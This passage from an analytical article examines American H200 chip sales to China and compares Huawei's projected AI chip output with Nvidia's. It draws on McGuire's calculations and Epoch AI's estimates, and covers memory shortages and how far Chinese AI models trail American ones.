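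By McGuire's standard, the 2026 sales probably did limited harm. They weren't trivial, because 80,000 H200s in one place would fill a large data center, but the chips went to several buyers. In November he complained mainly about who those buyers were. He found it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies had received over 30 percent of the chips. That figure matches the approvals, but the number of chips delivered is unknown. Inquisitr also reports that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and set strict conditions.

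McGuire also said that selling would make sense if AI turned out to be overvalued and of little strategic importance. He didn't believe this, and pointed out that the administration's other AI policies rest on the opposite assumption. Horowitz thought the best defense of the decision was to treat the competition as a marathon lasting a generation. On that view, no country could shut another out of the market over that time, so no single chip would be critical and American companies might as well sell. That is a reasonable case for exports, but it isn't Huang's or Sacks's, because if no country can shut another out, Nvidia can't expect to hold Huawei back by selling to China.

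Finally, McGuire concedes that Washington should reconsider what American companies may sell in China if the country could meet its own demand with its own chips. In that case, he told ChinaTalk, "it would be a different conversation".

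## How close is China to making enough chips of its own?

Meeting its own demand would be much easier for China than matching Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips. Sacks fears that Huawei will export cheap chips in bulk, but China would normally need a surplus first. McGuire's best-known figures measure only how far Huawei is from matching Nvidia.

### McGuire's calculation

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 shortly after Trump approved H200 sales, McGuire compared the product roadmaps Nvidia and Huawei had released that year. He measured each company's best chip by its TPP, then multiplied chip performance by an estimate of how many chips each company would make.

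The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. McGuire expected the gap to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027, though a few months earlier he had told ChinaTalk that it would be 26 times by then. Both forecasts depend on chips that nobody had built yet, and the difference between them shows how much such estimates can vary.

Estimates of Huawei's output also varied. The Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire therefore made a generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

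The 2025 figure is easy to check from chip performance and output. McGuire puts the 910C at 80 percent of the H200's TPP, or about 12,600. A top Blackwell chip has five times the 910C's TPP, or about 63,000. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, 80 percent of them Blackwell and the rest from the H200's generation.

| | Chips | TPP of each | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 800,000 | 12,600 | 10 billion |
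| Nvidia Blackwell | 3.6 million | 63,000 | 227 billion |
| Nvidia H200 generation | 900,000 | 15,800 | 14 billion |

Huawei's total compute is 4.2 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire's figure of 5 percent is slightly higher, probably because some Blackwell chips are slower than the best one. If Huawei made 400,000 chips, the figure would be 2.1 percent, and with the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 it would be about 1 percent. Huawei would have needed more than nine million 910Cs to produce half of Nvidia's compute.

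These are advertised speeds, and DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. Using 60 percent instead of 80 would lower Huawei's share to about 3 percent. But TPP also overstates the advantage of Nvidia's newest chips in training, because they are fastest with 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for running models.

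### Why Huawei can't make more

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML makes and that China can't buy. SMIC uses older machines with a longer wavelength, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's latest process, N+3, matches the density of N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometer process. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calculates that N+3 fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips.

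Defects hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. A factory prints many dies, or pieces of silicon, on one wafer, and a bigger die is more likely to contain a flaw. In an example from Epoch, the same density of flaws leaves 70 percent of phone dies working but only 12 percent of the largest AI dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data center chips for this reason. Huawei put a data center chip, the Ascend 950PR, into mass production on N+3 anyway, although it hasn't published what share of the dies work.

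Huawei also made the dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. In Epoch's example, each wafer would hold two-thirds more dies, and the share that work would roughly double. The 950's rated TPP is only about 8,000, well below the 910C's, but a wafer of dies for the 950 would supply about twice as much compute as one for the 910C. McGuire took the lower TPP as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. He may be right that SMIC struggles with large dies, but Huawei seems to have accepted a weaker chip to get more total compute.

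Memory now limits China's chip production more than dies do. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC's advanced production lines could turn out tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. But Chinese companies can't legally buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix or Samsung, and China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to make it in volume. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

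Huawei has responded to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by designing more than one version of its chip. Epoch thinks the 950PR uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. This memory suits the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's text, better than the later stage, when it generates the reply. Huawei saves its HBM for another version, the 950DT.

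### How the forecast compares with 2026

Epoch's estimates are the best outside check on McGuire's:

| | McGuire's generous case | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips in 2026 | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips in 2026 | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 | 4 percent | Under 4 percent |

McGuire called his generous assumptions "very aggressive", but for 2025 they match Epoch's central estimate. His middle case, which gave Huawei less than 3 percent of Nvidia's compute, was probably too low. His main conclusion holds up well, since Epoch's highest plausible share for 2026 is only 6 percent. Epoch compares most chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, so its result doesn't depend on Nvidia's 4-bit speeds. But like McGuire, it multiplies advertised performance by estimated output.

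Huawei's revenue suggests that Epoch's count may be high. The company expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Spread over Epoch's 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, half the roughly $16,000 that Tom's Hardware cites for a 950PR card. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for only 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. However, the revenue forecast dates from April and counts only orders Huawei already had, and the company has raised prices since. On any of these figures, Huawei is far behind Nvidia, whose total revenue in a single quarter is nearly ten times what Huawei expected from AI chips in the whole year.

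Much of Huawei's output so far has also depended on foreign parts. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. That is enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs, more than Huawei made in 2025. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor measure of what China can make alone. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. It thinks only 240,000 of them will contain Chinese-made HBM, while another 750,000 will be 950PRs, which don't use HBM.

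No independent laboratory has published a test of the 950PR against Nvidia's H20, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Huawei advertises 2.8 times the H20's performance, which is about the ratio of the two chips' TPP, so the claim probably comes from specifications rather than tests on real models. The 950PR has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, so the H20 could be faster at writing long replies. The roadmap promised that the chip would perform two quadrillion 4-bit operations a second (2 petaflops), according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, but the 950PR card that reached the market delivers 1.56 petaflops, about a fifth less.

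Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models and generating replies, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than before, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the end of 2027. Epoch reports that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems may be delayed until 2028. By Epoch's figures, the current Rubin is about nine times as fast as the Ascend 960. If both schedule changes hold, Nvidia's lead in 2027 will be closer to nine times than to McGuire's figure of seventeen, but still larger than today's lead of about seven.

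#### Other chipmakers and larger systems

McGuire's study leaves out China's other chipmakers, such as Cambricon. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Cambricon's market share is likely to grow. McGuire estimates that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add about 12 percent to Huawei's compute in the generous case for 2025. He also leaves out Google, whose chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's compute, so counting every chipmaker favors the United States. Chinese chipmakers also compete for the same memory, so Cambricon's growth may be partly offset by lower output at Huawei.

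Huang said China can make up for weak chips by using more of them, and Huawei builds systems for this purpose. Its CloudMatrix links 384 910Cs, which on paper have about the same compute as one Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwells. Larger systems with 8,192 Ascend 950s are due by the end of 2026. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in building these large systems, but warns that chips at opposite ends of one share connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system.

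McGuire told ChinaTalk that his analyses assumed China could link chips without any loss, but he objects that linking chips doesn't produce more of them. In his case most generous to China, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

### What the H200 would add

McGuire used the same arithmetic in his warning about the H200. Three million of them would have a combined TPP of about 47 billion. In his generous case, Huawei would produce chips totaling about 21 billion in 2026 and 32 billion in 2027. He concluded that the H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the H200s would give each company enough for a data center nearly three times the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest operating at the time.

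He chose the scenario of three million H200s before January's rule, which would allow about one million. His later estimate that one million would add 250 percent to China's supply implies that China's own chips would provide the equivalent of 400,000 H200s. Epoch's figure for Huawei alone is 880,000, so a million H200s would still roughly double the supply. The 80,000 or so that Nvidia appears to have delivered last quarter would add about 9 percent.

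### Why Chinese models are only months behind

In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby objected to McGuire that if chips matter this much, Chinese models should be far behind. Mallaby, who is also at CFR, supported the original controls but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success and a trip to China. He estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by three to six months, and he argued that with so short a lag, how quickly companies put AI to use may matter more.

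McGuire replied that the controls become more punishing as AI needs more compute. He says in his study that the compute used for a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, matching a six-month-old model takes about half the compute of a new one, and the compute needed to stay six months behind doubles every six months. A country whose supply grows more slowly can keep up for a while and then fall behind. He added that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

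The growth rate also raises a problem for McGuire. A model two years behind the leaders would need only about an eighteenth of the latest model's compute. Huawei makes about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's compute, so one might expect Chinese models to lag by around two years, but Mallaby saw a lag of months. Part of the explanation is that Nvidia's output serves the whole world and mostly doesn't go into training leading models. Chinese developers have also used rented, smuggled and older Nvidia chips, and McGuire said that distillation helps them follow American models more cheaply. They have therefore had more compute than Huawei's output suggests, and these other sources may explain much of their success.

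McGuire told Mallaby it was "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the compute to complete a leading training run in a reasonable time. Huawei's 2026 output makes it look unlikely that China will be completely unable to do so in 2027. Even without the 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, that output equals about 500,000 H200s, nearly twice Colossus. But the chips will be split among many companies, which also need them to serve customers. Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

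### Meeting demand at home and selling abroad

China could satisfy its own companies with far less than Nvidia's output. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones. If spending reflected demand, China would need roughly a seventh of the American supply. Huawei's output would still fall short by a factor of perhaps two to four, compared with about 25 for matching Nvidia's. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend so little because they can't get the chips, in which case demand is higher than their spending suggests.

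There is good evidence that demand exceeds supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center, which is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admits it can't keep up with orders. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but Nvidia sells so little there that Ascend chips could still be in severely short supply.

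The shortage could ease as China makes more memory. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM to grow twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028. Epoch calculates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would then produce the equivalent of about a million H100s a year, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output at that time. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it might cover much of China's demand if demand grew slowly, though McGuire expects demand to grow faster than supply.

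Huawei is keeping its chips mainly in China for now and plans to export very few, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). It has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and The Straits Times describes it as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. Beijing could send a few thousand chips to a friendly government even while Chinese companies are waiting for theirs. But cheap exports on the scale Sacks fears would take far more chips than Huawei can spare. McGuire points out that H200 sales to China could free some of Huawei's chips for export.
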